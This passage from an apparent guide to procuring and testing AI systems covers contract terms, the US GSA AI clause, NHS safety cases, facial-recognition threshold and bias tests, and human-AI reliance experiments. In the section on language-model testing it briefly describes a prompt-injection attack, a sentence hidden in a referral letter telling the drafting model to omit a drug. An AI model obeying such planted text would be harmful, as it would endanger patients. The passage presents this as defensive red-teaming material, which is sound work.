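The performance answer is the worst of the four, although it is the only one that reports a test result. The supplier does not say what the 98% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of facts, and each letter contains 20, then about a third of letters contain at least one mistake, assuming mistakes are independent. The supplier also does not say who judged the letters, which version they tested or whether the product had been tuned on the same cases. The remark about doctors is about the hospital's staff, and the supplier has no evidence about them.

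An acceptable answer might read as follows. "Two pharmacists compared 600 letters with the patients' records. The letters came from three hospitals that took no part in development. Nine letters (1.5%) omitted a drug or gave a wrong dose. Six of the nine were among the 80 patients taking ten or more drugs." This answer is less flattering than the first. The error rate for patients taking ten or more drugs is 7.5%, and the hospital may decide that the product is unsafe for them. But the reviewers can ask for the 600 letters and check a sample.

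The answer about training data passes even though it is partly a refusal. The hospital wants to know whether the letters are correct, and it can test that without knowing what data the model was trained on. An intelligence agency worried about tampering might reasonably fail the same answer.

### Contract terms that make later checks possible

A supplier may stop answering a buyer's questions after the sale, so the buyer's access to evidence depends on the contract. A lawyer in law enforcement told Powell and Oswald that "contract is king". *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a September 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive already tells buyers to consider access to data, algorithms and models. But the ministry's standard contract conditions were written for patents and technical drawings, and do not cover training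 data or *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training.

The terms below draw on both studies, except that a hospital or police force would need less than an army.

| Term | What the supplier agrees to do | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Test access | Let the buyer, or an assessor it chooses, run its own cases on the product as staff use it | Checking the supplier's figures, and checking again after a change |
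| Logs | Record each request and output with the date, model version and settings, and let the buyer export them | Tracing a bad output to the layer that caused it |
| Notice of changes | Announce changes at every layer in advance and keep the old version available meanwhile | Comparing the two versions before staff rely on the new one |
| Incident reports | Report and fix faults, including those that other customers find, and preserve the system's state when harm occurs | Avoiding errors that have already happened elsewhere, and investigating new ones |
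| Upstream disclosure | Name the models and components inside the product and the countries where they run | Knowing whose changes and whose laws could affect the system |
| Exit | Return the buyer's data in a usable form, help with the move and give notice before ending the service | Being able to stop using the product |

The other contract terms depend on the exit terms, because a hospital that can't produce letters without DischargeDraft will probably keep using it after a failed test. CSIS recommends that contracts name a successor supplier in advance and require tools for moving to another system. It also wants suppliers to deposit training data, weights and settings with a neutral third party, an arrangement called *escrow*, so that the ministry could recover them if the supplier failed or stopped cooperating.

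Escrow suits a supplier that trained its own model, but the company behind DischargeDraft rents its model and has no weights to deposit. Powell and Oswald, drawing on Ian Brown, advise saving dated versions of a system so that investigators can examine them after an accident. A supplier that rents its model can save its instructions, the inputs, the outputs and the version name, which may be enough to show which layer changed, but it can't promise that anyone will be able to run the old model again.

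CSIS also addresses how much to retest after an update. The European Defence Agency found in 2025 that military AI needs updates too often for a full approval process each time. CSIS therefore proposes a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on recent data for the same task, and full scrutiny for a new design, a new use or a changed level of risk. This distinction is sensible as long as routine updates are still tested. For example, retraining a face-matching algorithm on recent photographs would count as routine, but it could raise the false positive rate for one ethnic group. The buyer could check for this with little effort by rerunning its fixed test cases and comparing results for each group.

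The study also proposes that contracts state in advance what triggers a decision about retraining, such as falling performance or operators' incident reports, and name the person who decides. Contracts would also set aside money for monitoring, since unfunded work tends not to happen. CSIS has no trial showing that such contracts work better. Standard wording should at least save time, which the ministry now has less of. A new fast lane for software and AI aims to award contracts in three months, whereas large contracts used to take an average of six and a half years. Other buyers can start from existing texts, such as the model clauses from the City of Amsterdam and the European Commission that Powell and Oswald point to.

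### The US government's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US federal government, wrote many such terms into a standard clause in 2026. The February draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for any kind of AI capability. The final clause is narrower. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies where the government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. A federal hospital that bought DischargeDraft could rely on the clause, but a federal police agency that bought a face search system with no language model would have to negotiate its own terms.

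GSA issued the clause as a departure from its existing rules, effective from 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow. Wiley Rein, Zava and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describe these main requirements:

- The contractor reports, within seven calendar days, any material change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, worsens performance or weakens safeguards.
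- Before replacing a model, it makes reasonable efforts to let the government use the successor alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- The government may run its own automated tests on the system as configured for its users, and may suspend use at any time.
- The contractor provides a summary of the steps that the system recorded, including which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved.
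- It reports material violations of the clause within 72 hours.
- When the contract ends, it deletes government data, including any model weights adapted with that data, and documents the deletion.

The clause also overrides the contractor's terms of service where the two conflict. Otherwise, an employee who clicks "I agree" could waive the right to test.

Several of these rights are weaker than they look. Zava notes that the seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies the harmful change, so the warning can come long after the change. A contractor that never tests for bias won't identify a change that introduces it, so the notice period never starts. A buyer copying the clause would do better to ask for notice of every change. The law firm PilieroMazza read GSA's June draft as requiring notice even of routine model updates and changes of provider.

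"Reasonable efforts" is also less than a guarantee, and the contractor promises even less when a company upstream makes the decision. It must then pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor once one is available. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a contractor that used all five days would have left a federal buyer 54 days, which is enough for a 30-day comparison only if the contractor adapts its product to the new model within about the first three weeks.

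Vendors objected to the drafts on other grounds. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics of the June version. They disliked the possible exclusion of open-source AI and a demand that models follow "unbiased AI principles", and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* pointed to the burden on contractors, who would have to ensure compliance by AI providers that have no government contract and may not know they are supporting one. The complaint is fair for a company like the supplier of DischargeDraft, which cannot dictate terms to a large model developer.

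GSA conceded much of this. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that by June GSA had already dropped its demand for a licence to use the contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", and had let contractors leave trade secrets out of their documentation. After a termination for cause, the final clause caps what a contractor pays towards decommissioning a system at 25% of the value of the affected order. Nvidia had argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who made the model, and the clause now binds only subcontractors that handle government data.

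The data rule protects government information well, but it does less for assurance. If a contractor downloads an openly available model and runs it on its own servers, the model's developer never handles government data, so the clause places no duty on the one company that knows how the model was trained. The contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, but it can't supply evidence about the training that only the developer has.

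Civil liberties groups and an industry body still had reservations about the final text, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, said that several parts could keep firms out of government work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director objected to the government's right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", because nobody knows exactly what that means. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version was much better than the drafts but still left some room for officials to put political pressure on vendors. The vagueness is also a problem for testing, because two examiners without a definition of ideological content could reach opposite verdicts on the same output, and the vendor could not check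 either verdict.

### Two safety cases in the NHS

England's National Health Service divides the work between seller and user more clearly, with two standards for clinical risk in health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. Both have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The versions in use in 2025 dated from 2018, and NHS England was reviewing them, so a buyer should check the current text.

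Each standard requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each also requires a *hazard log*, which lists what could harm patients and what controls the risk. The third requirement is a safety case report, which contains the argument, based on the log, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The hospital uses the manufacturer's report as a starting point but has to write its own.

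For DischargeDraft, both logs would include a letter that omits a drug. The manufacturer might control this by copying the drug list from the record and highlighting any difference from the draft. The hospital would have to add two facts that the manufacturer could not have known: one ward still keeps its drug charts on paper, so the list in the record is incomplete, and junior doctors often sign 20 letters at the end of a shift.

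This arrangement prevents a hospital from treating the supplier's safety case as its own. In a police version, Cognitec might write a safety case for its algorithm, and each force might write one for its searches and arrests. The arrangement helps less with the third layer, because the developer of a general-purpose model does not normally count as the manufacturer of the hospital's product. The supplier therefore has to account for the model in its own safety case, using whatever the developer will tell it.

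### When the supplier refuses

Some refusals matter more than others. A buyer can check most of what is important without the source code if the supplier allows unlimited testing, but not if the supplier provides extensive documents and forbids testing. Where the obstacle is a trade secret, Powell and Oswald suggest letting an auditor examine the material under a protected arrangement and give the buyer the findings without revealing the secret. A warranty, in which the supplier accepts liability if its statement proves false, can also make up for some missing information. However, it only compensates for harm afterwards, which does little for someone who has already been held in a cell overnight.

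If neither works, the buyer completes the card as far as it can and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. *Black-box tests* can fill some of the gaps. The tester supplies inputs with known answers and examines the outputs, without looking inside the system. A test with labelled photographs can reveal the kind of ethnic bias that government tests found in the Cognitec algorithm, without the training data. The buyer should keep its test cases away from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the product to them, and should check that the licence allows such tests. Black-box tests cannot show whether the supplier collected its data lawfully, and they are unlikely to find a fault that appears once in 100,000 cases or only when an attacker triggers it. A full test also has to include the staff and the place of use.

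When a supplier gives only a partial answer, the best response is often to use the system more narrowly. In the invented figures above, DischargeDraft made serious mistakes in 3 of 520 letters (about 0.6%) for patients taking fewer than ten drugs. The hospital could use it for those patients and let doctors write the other letters themselves. A police force that knows little about its face-matching algorithm could likewise restrict searches to serious crimes and clear pictures. Such restrictions should be enforced with a technical block where possible, because busy staff forget rules.

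Refusing to buy can do harm too. Without DischargeDraft, some letters will go out late, and a late letter can also leave a patient on the wrong drug. Powell and Oswald note that a supplier may be the only source of an advanced system and may hold most of the bargaining power. A single hospital has far less bargaining power than GSA, so hospitals or police forces have good reason to negotiate together. But a buyer that can neither test a system nor obtain its logs cannot find out whether the system is doing harm. That may be tolerable for a tool that drafts meeting minutes, but a police force should not buy a face search system on those terms, however few alternatives it has.

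## Testing the whole system in the place where it will be used

Once a supplier has agreed to tests, the buyer can move toward real use in steps, starting where mistakes harm nobody. Both a police force with a new face search and the hospital that bought DischargeDraft could take the five steps below.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Run the configured system on local cases with known answers | Whether it copes with the force's own pictures or the hospital's own records | Staff time to collect cases and establish the right answers |
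| Choose a threshold | How many right answers the organisation gives up to avoid each wrong one | Little computing, but a senior person must decide which errors matter more |
| Break the results down by group | Whether errors fall mainly on one ethnic group, sex or age band | Many more cases, because each group needs enough of its own |
| Run silently beside existing practice | How the system handles ordinary weeks, including cases no tester would have thought of | Double work, and the use of personal data before anyone benefits |
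| Run a limited live pilot | What staff do with the outputs, and what happens to people afterwards | Real harm if the system fails, and staff to follow up every alert |

The configured system is the version, settings, database and surrounding software that staff will use. The Police National Database, for instance, runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, although version 5.9 is current. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the company as saying that later upgrades improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. That may well be true, but a test of version 5.9 would not have shown how version 5.5 performed in police searches.

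For local test cases, a police force could take closed investigations in which DNA or a confession identified the offender, and search with the original picture. It should also include people who are not in the database, for whom a correct search returns no match. Closed cases probably make the software look slightly more accurate than it is, because police are more likely to solve a case when the picture is clear.

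### The test of the national police algorithm

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, reports the most detailed public test of the Cognitec algorithm. The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from police cadets and agencies for actors and extras. Each volunteer had custody-style photographs taken, as well as pictures on a police-type smartphone and an ordinary camera, and nearly all also took selfies. The testers then added one custody-style picture of each volunteer to a set of about 180,000 real custody images, with about 30,000 images for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

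The testers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was in the database. With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of them. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the person is not in the database. The testers therefore ran another 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own picture removed, so that every candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

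| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a hit rate of "over 99%" at the setting police use, but does not name the setting. The omission matters because lowering the setting from 0.80 to 0.70 barely changes the hit rate but raises the share of searches that produce a wrong candidate from one in 37 to one in three.

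The group averages also hide differences within groups. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%). At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found only 83% of Black men, compared with 99% of Asian men.

At 0.85, the laboratory judged the differences between groups too small to be statistically significant. But only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings "with no significant demographic variation in performance". Anyone relying on that statement should ask how many people from each group were tested.

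Laboratory conditions were easier than those in police work. The photographers retook blurred smartphone pictures, and most of the volunteers faced the camera, whereas police submit frames from doorbell cameras and CCTV. The National Physical Laboratory warns that picture quality changes the scores, so a police force may need different thresholds for different kinds of picture.

The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's, with some 19 million images, and a larger database contains more lookalikes. If every image had the same small, independent chance of a false match, the 0.2% rate at 0.85 would become roughly 19%. The real figure is probably lower, because false matches concentrate on certain faces, but the laboratory's rates do not predict those of the national system.

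The pictures that police submit also affect the outcome. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%. When the testers reweighted the searches to match arrest numbers, the shares became 9% and 29%, although the bias in the algorithm had not changed. A Black woman in the database still runs a higher risk of being wrongly listed as a candidate in any search for someone who resembles her, so a force needs both the rates by group and the totals from its own searches.

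### Choosing a threshold

Police run around 25,000 searches of the national database each month. Suppose the right person is in the database for a tenth of them. On the laboratory's figures, a threshold of 0.75 would produce about 2,490 correct identifications, but it would also return wrong candidates in about 2,950 searches for people who are not in the database. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would lose about 50 of the correct identifications and reduce those 2,950 searches with wrong candidates to about 45.

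On those numbers, the higher threshold is an easy choice. The choice is harder with blurred footage, because correct matches also score lower and a high threshold removes more of them. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The forces may have been losing real offenders, but the number of potential suspects can't show this, because wrong names also lengthen the list. They needed a set of closed cases with real footage to count how many offenders the system missed at each setting.

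Whoever chooses the threshold should then check it on cases that were not used to choose it, since the best setting for one batch of pictures usually performs a little worse on the next. A threshold is also specific to one algorithm, so the 0.64 that London police use with software from the Japanese company NEC cannot be compared with 0.80 on Cognitec's scale.

### Running silently

In *silent running*, the system processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. DischargeDraft could write a letter for every patient going home while doctors wrote their own as usual, and a pharmacist could compare the two. For a face search, an analyst outside the investigation could search with each new picture, lock the results away and compare them with the outcome once detectives had closed the case.

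Testing the system where it will be used shows things that a prepared test set leaves out, such as how many pictures are unusable, how often the connection fails and how many candidates an operator would face on a busy day. But the right answer is often unknown. If the software named a man whom detectives never investigated, nobody knows whether it was right. The tester can count how often the software and the detectives disagree, but has to investigate at least a sample of those cases to learn who was wrong.

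The organisation also needs a rule for when to act on the system's output during silent running. If DischargeDraft lists a dangerous drug that the doctor's letter omits, the pharmacist has to speak up, and should record the case separately so that the intervention does not distort the comparison. With live cameras, silent running avoids stopping innocent people but still scans their faces, and whether police should scan crowds at all is a separate question. Staff never see the output during silent running, so a live pilot is needed to show how they would respond to it.

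### Why the same error rate can mean different things

The Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces with live cameras in the year to September 2025. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. British Transport Police, which polices the railways, began its own trial at London stations in February 2026. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, gives the results up to June.

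| | Met, year to September 2025 | BTP, February to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | About 330,000 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 1 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| False alerts as a share of all alerts | 0.5% | 100% |

At the Met's rate of true alerts, 330,000 faces would have produced about 217. BTP had none, so its precision was zero even though its false positive rate matched the Met's.

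Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported at the end of September that the trial had since grown. BTP had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of about £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. A single false match is compatible with a rate anywhere from one in 90,000 faces to one in 20 million, so "the same rate as the Met" is only a rough statement.

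A British Transport Police (BTP) spokesperson, quoted in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026), said in August that no alert had led to a confirmed match, and that the force had set a "deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentification. The threshold can't fully explain the lack of confirmed matches. BTP gives it as 0.64, and the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the same figure for every deployment. Both forces use software from the same company. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* describes a Met trial of similar size in Croydon, in which fixed cameras scanned 470,000 faces. That trial also had one false alert, but officers made 173 arrests.

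The watchlists are a likelier cause. The Met's contain 17,000 to 18,000 entries on most days. BTP includes only people it is looking for itself, and its policy for the trial limits the list mainly to serious offences, crimes with victims and certain court orders (British Transport Police, 2026). During the deployments, officers arrested four people wanted by other forces, who would not have been on the list. The setting may also matter. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records seven true alerts from 10,103 faces in the city centre on 9 January, and two from 12,113 at the airport five days later, with a watchlist of similar size.

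Official sources sometimes confuse the two rates. British Transport Police tell the public that, in the Met's experience, about "1 in 230,000 recognitions" is incorrect. That figure only makes sense as a share of faces, because one in 208 alerts was incorrect in the Met's annual figures.

Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, also measures false alerts as a share of the people who pass the camera, and suggests a rate of 0.1% or less in most scenarios. This limit is so loose that the Met could have had about 3,100 false alerts in the year without exceeding it, which is more than the total number of alerts it had. A force should therefore also set a limit on the share of alerts that are false.

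### Reading the results of a live pilot

The Met's record for 2026 shows how much more a force can learn from publishing figures for each deployment. Its entries up to 7 September total about 4.1 million faces, 2,400 alerts and 13 confirmed false alerts. Both error rates were almost the same as in the previous year, but results varied a lot between deployments. In Cricklewood on 3 August, one of the six alerts was false, while a deployment on Tottenham Court Road in April scanned 55,970 faces and had 14 alerts, all of which the Met counts as true.

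The record lists about 40 of the year's alerts as true but unconfirmed, presumably because officers did not establish who the person was. If all of them were wrong, false alerts would make up about 2% of the total instead of 0.5%. That is still low, but an auditor should calculate the worst case as well as the reported one. The record also has rows that cannot be right, such as a King's Cross deployment in May with three alerts, three arrests and no alerts counted as true or false.

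Small numbers make group comparisons hard. Eight of the ten people whom the Met's system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the racial mix of the people who walked past the cameras. If half of them were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, but if a quarter were, it would do so only about 0.04% of the time. The system deletes unmatched faces immediately, so the Met would need observers at a sample of sites to estimate the mix.

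A pilot can also be too small to test the relevant claim. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* describes a trial at the port of Holyhead that scanned about 7,500 faces without a false alert. Under the rule of dividing 3 by the number of cases, this result supports a false alert rate below one in 2,500, which meets the College's limit. The trial can't show that the system performs as well as the Met's, which produces about one false alert per 300,000 faces.

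Measuring a system's benefits also requires a comparison with policing that doesn't use it. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with a year earlier. Crime also fell during BTP's deployments, even though the system made no correct matches, and BTP credited the extra officers and wider police work. Some of the Croydon reduction could have the same cause. To isolate the effect of the cameras, a force could send the same number of officers to similar places on similar days, and choose at random which days to use the cameras.

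### Counting the people the system misses

When a wanted person passes a police facial recognition camera without triggering an alert, no officer learns of it and the miss goes unrecorded. Live use therefore gives the number of true alerts but not the total number of wanted people who walked past, so nobody can calculate the hit rate. Even the record of a camera pointed at the pavement would look perfect, because it would raise no false alerts and nobody would know whom it had missed.

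The Met's low false alert rate may partly result from street conditions that also cause the system to miss offenders. Computer Weekly reports that an earlier laboratory test of NEC's software, with a threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000, found one false match per 6,000 people. In 2026 the Met had about one per 313,000 faces with a longer watchlist. The higher threshold accounts for some of the improvement. But people in the street also look at their phones and turn away from cameras, which lowers all the match scores, including those of people on the watchlist.

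To estimate how many people on the watchlist the system misses, a force can add volunteers' photographs to the list and ask them to walk past the camera at recorded times, mixed in with the crowd. If 80 of 100 passes raise an alert, the hit rate is about 80%, with a margin of roughly eight points either way. At that rate, the Met's 2,067 true alerts would mean that about 500 more wanted people had walked past unnoticed. The 80% is an invented figure, and only a test with volunteers could supply a real one. Such a test would be especially useful for BTP, because it would show whether the cameras fail to recognise people in stations or whether nobody on the list came by.

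Tests with volunteers can mislead in several ways. Volunteers who know where the camera is may look straight at it. Their photographs are usually new, but a custody image may be years old, so the tester should use old photographs where possible. The volunteers should vary in ethnicity, sex and age, and the groups need to be fairly large, because with 100 people in each of two groups, a difference of ten percentage points is only just distinguishable from chance. Volunteers also do not try to avoid the police. BTP puts up signs and offers routes that avoid the cameras, and wanted people have more reason than most to use those routes.

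Retrospective searches and medical tools also need planted cases. An analyst can add pictures of people known to be in the database to an operator's normal queue, and a hospital can add made-up patient records with a known drug change. Someone must remove these cases before they lead to an arrest or a prescription.

### Testing language-model applications

Systems that answer in free text have no single score to set a threshold on, so testers rely more on varying who asks the questions. The US standards institute NIST did this in the pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), launched in 2024. The pilot used simple tasks as stand-ins for riskier ones, such as discussing television series without revealing the plot in place of protecting confidential information.

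| Level | Who asks | What it can find | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Testers with prepared questions | Whether the application does what its developer claims, on the same questions each time | Anything outside the list |
| Red teaming | People trying to make it fail | How the safeguards break, and how much effort that takes | How often failure happens in ordinary use |
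| Field testing | People using it as they normally would | Failures that users run into by accident, and how they react to them | Rare failures and determined attacks |

The levels of testing can give different results without any of them being wrong. An application might reveal no plot details in the prepared test, reveal one after ten minutes of trickery, and reveal plots to ordinary viewers who only asked whether a series was worth finishing. For DischargeDraft, the prepared test would use sample records, the attack might be a sentence hidden in a referral letter that tells the model to leave out a drug, and the field test would have real doctors use the system. ARIA's field testing is closer to real use than a benchmark is, but a volunteer chatting about television has less at stake than a doctor with 20 letters to sign, so the hospital would still need its own pilot.

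Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, run in 2025 by the AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology regulator, paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist firms to test applications that the organisations were already using or about to use. The participants found that choosing what to test took much of the effort, because general lists of AI risks did not show which failures mattered in a particular business. Hardly any organisations had suitable test data ready, so testers had to build it with people who knew the work.

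They also concluded that checking only the final answer may not be enough. Many such applications first retrieve documents and then write a reply from them. If a hospital's tester looks only at the letter and finds a drug missing, the error could have occurred in either the retrieval or the writing, and each needs a different repair. The tester can find out which by checking the retrieved documents separately.

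Many testers used another language model to grade the answers, which the pilot's report recommends doing with skill and caution. The grading model also makes mistakes. If pharmacists found 20 serious errors in a sample of letters and the grading model caught 14, it would have missed 30%. A measured error rate of 1% would then mean a true rate of about 1.4%, before subtracting any false alarms. The pilot gathered practical lessons from organisations that chose to take part, so it can't show how often applications of this kind fail.

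### When the pilot contradicts the bias test

Amsterdam followed most of the steps in the table and still got an unexpected result. Its Smart Check model scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged some for city staff to investigate for possible errors or fraud. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the developers left out nationality, sex and age, and chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect. A test on past cases still showed that the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. After the developers reweighted the cases in the training data, this gap almost disappeared.

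The city then tried the model on new applications in 2023. The model was biased again, but in the other direction, and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam ended the project.

A likely reason for the disagreement is that the past cases were not a fair sample of applicants. The city knew the right answer only for people it had investigated, and caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. Reweighting balanced the errors among those people, but the pilot's applicants were a different mix. Chance may also have contributed, because a short pilot wrongly flags few people in each group.

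Silent running would have revealed part of the problem more cheaply. It would have shown that the model flagged a different mix of people than in the test, but not which flags were wrong, because finding that out takes an investigation. A better design would also investigate a random sample of the applications that neither the model nor the caseworkers flagged. This would give the city an unbiased error rate for each group and a count of the cases that both had missed. Some people with nothing wrong in their applications would be investigated by chance, so the checks should be as light as possible.

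## Measuring whether people decide better with the system

A live pilot records what staff do with a system's outputs, but it can't show what they would have decided without the system. If caseworkers with a new tool make good decisions, they may have been good at the job already, or the cases may have been easy that month. An experiment can separate the tool's effect from these other explanations by comparing people alone, the system alone, and people with the system on the same cases.

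### Setting up the three conditions

Suppose a police force has 60 face-search operators and 120 closed cases with known answers. Each operator judges a random half of the cases with the software's score on the screen and the other half without it. Every case then receives about 30 judgements with the score and 30 without. If operators chose when to use the software, the keenest would probably use it most, and they may also be the most skilled, which could make the software look more helpful than it is.

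Participants should not judge the same case twice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases alone and then, on the same day, diagnosed the same 40 with a language model's help, so some of any improvement could have come from seeing the cases a second time.

The force also has to define "people alone" and "the system alone". No operator can search 19 million images by eye, so "people alone" would mean operators comparing the same pairs of faces without a score. "The system alone" needs a rule for turning scores into decisions, such as accepting the top candidate if it scores above the threshold and otherwise reporting no match.

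A language model's test results also depend on how testers put the question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined a finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. More natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 points, and some of the failures arose because testers had required the model to answer with a letter from A to D. The paper also points out that whoever writes up a medical case has already done much of the thinking, so testers should give the system what real users would type.

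### Two reliance rates

People's accuracy with the system depends on how often they follow its advice when it is right, which should be close to 100%, and how often they follow it when it is wrong, which should be close to zero. Training that only tells staff to trust the system more, or less, is likely to move both rates in the same direction.

The two British arrests show why a police force needs both numbers. Officers accepted a wrong match in Alvi Choudhury's case, while the operator in the South Wales case ignored a score of 37.3%, which was in effect advice to discard the candidate. More trust in the software would have prevented the South Wales arrest but not Choudhury's.

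*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. A high rate of following wrong advice does not prove automation bias, because people might have made the same mistakes unaided. Suppose operators working alone are right 80% of the time, whether or not the system is right. They would agree with 20% of its wrong answers by coincidence. If they accept 70% of its wrong answers when they see them, the extra 50 percentage points measure the automation bias. People and software often struggle with the same cases, so the coincidental share may well exceed 20%. The force therefore has to measure it in the people-alone condition.

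*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were unaided. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is hard to check, and that the software's explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

### When an operator adds accuracy

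For a yes-or-no decision, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *r* the share of its right advice that operators follow, and *w* the share of its wrong advice that they follow. Then:

joint accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

If the system is right in 90% of cases, and operators follow its right advice 95% of the time and its wrong advice 70% of the time, their accuracy with the system is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 88.5%. That is higher than the operators' 80% without the system but lower than the system's 90% without them. In 1,000 decisions, the operators correct 30 of the system's 100 errors but reject 45 of its 900 right answers.

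An operator therefore adds accuracy only by correcting more errors than they introduce:

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*) > *a* × (1 − *r*)

With the numbers above, operators who still followed 95% of right advice would have to reject more than 45% of wrong advice to be right more often than the system. Outperforming the system becomes harder as it improves, because operators have fewer errors to correct and more right answers they could mistakenly reject.

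| System's accuracy | Right advice operators can reject before accuracy falls, if they catch 30% of errors | The same limit, if they catch every error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

If a question has more than two possible answers, someone who rejects wrong advice may choose another wrong answer. The tester should then replace (1 − *w*) with the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person answers correctly.

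### What the experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard summary of the older evidence. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, as MIT Sloan reports, and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while gains were greater in tasks that involved creating content. Combinations also did better where people outperformed the AI, which fits the formula, since a weaker system leaves more errors for people to correct.

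Those experiments used AI systems that are now several years old, but later trials with language models show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which researchers randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. In the trial of medical advice for the public that Raman and colleagues later reanalysed, Bean and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,300 people to work out what was wrong in a written medical scenario, either with a language model or by their usual means. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions.

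| Trial | Measure | People alone | System alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial, 50 doctors | Score for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | About 90% | 76% |
| Bean and colleagues, about 1,300 members of the public | Found the condition | No worse than with a model | 95% | 34% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 46 doctors | Right answers | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

For Bean and colleagues' trial, Raman and colleagues' 64% for conversation with real users is a fairer value for *a* than the 95% for complete case descriptions. People in the trial still did far worse than 64%.

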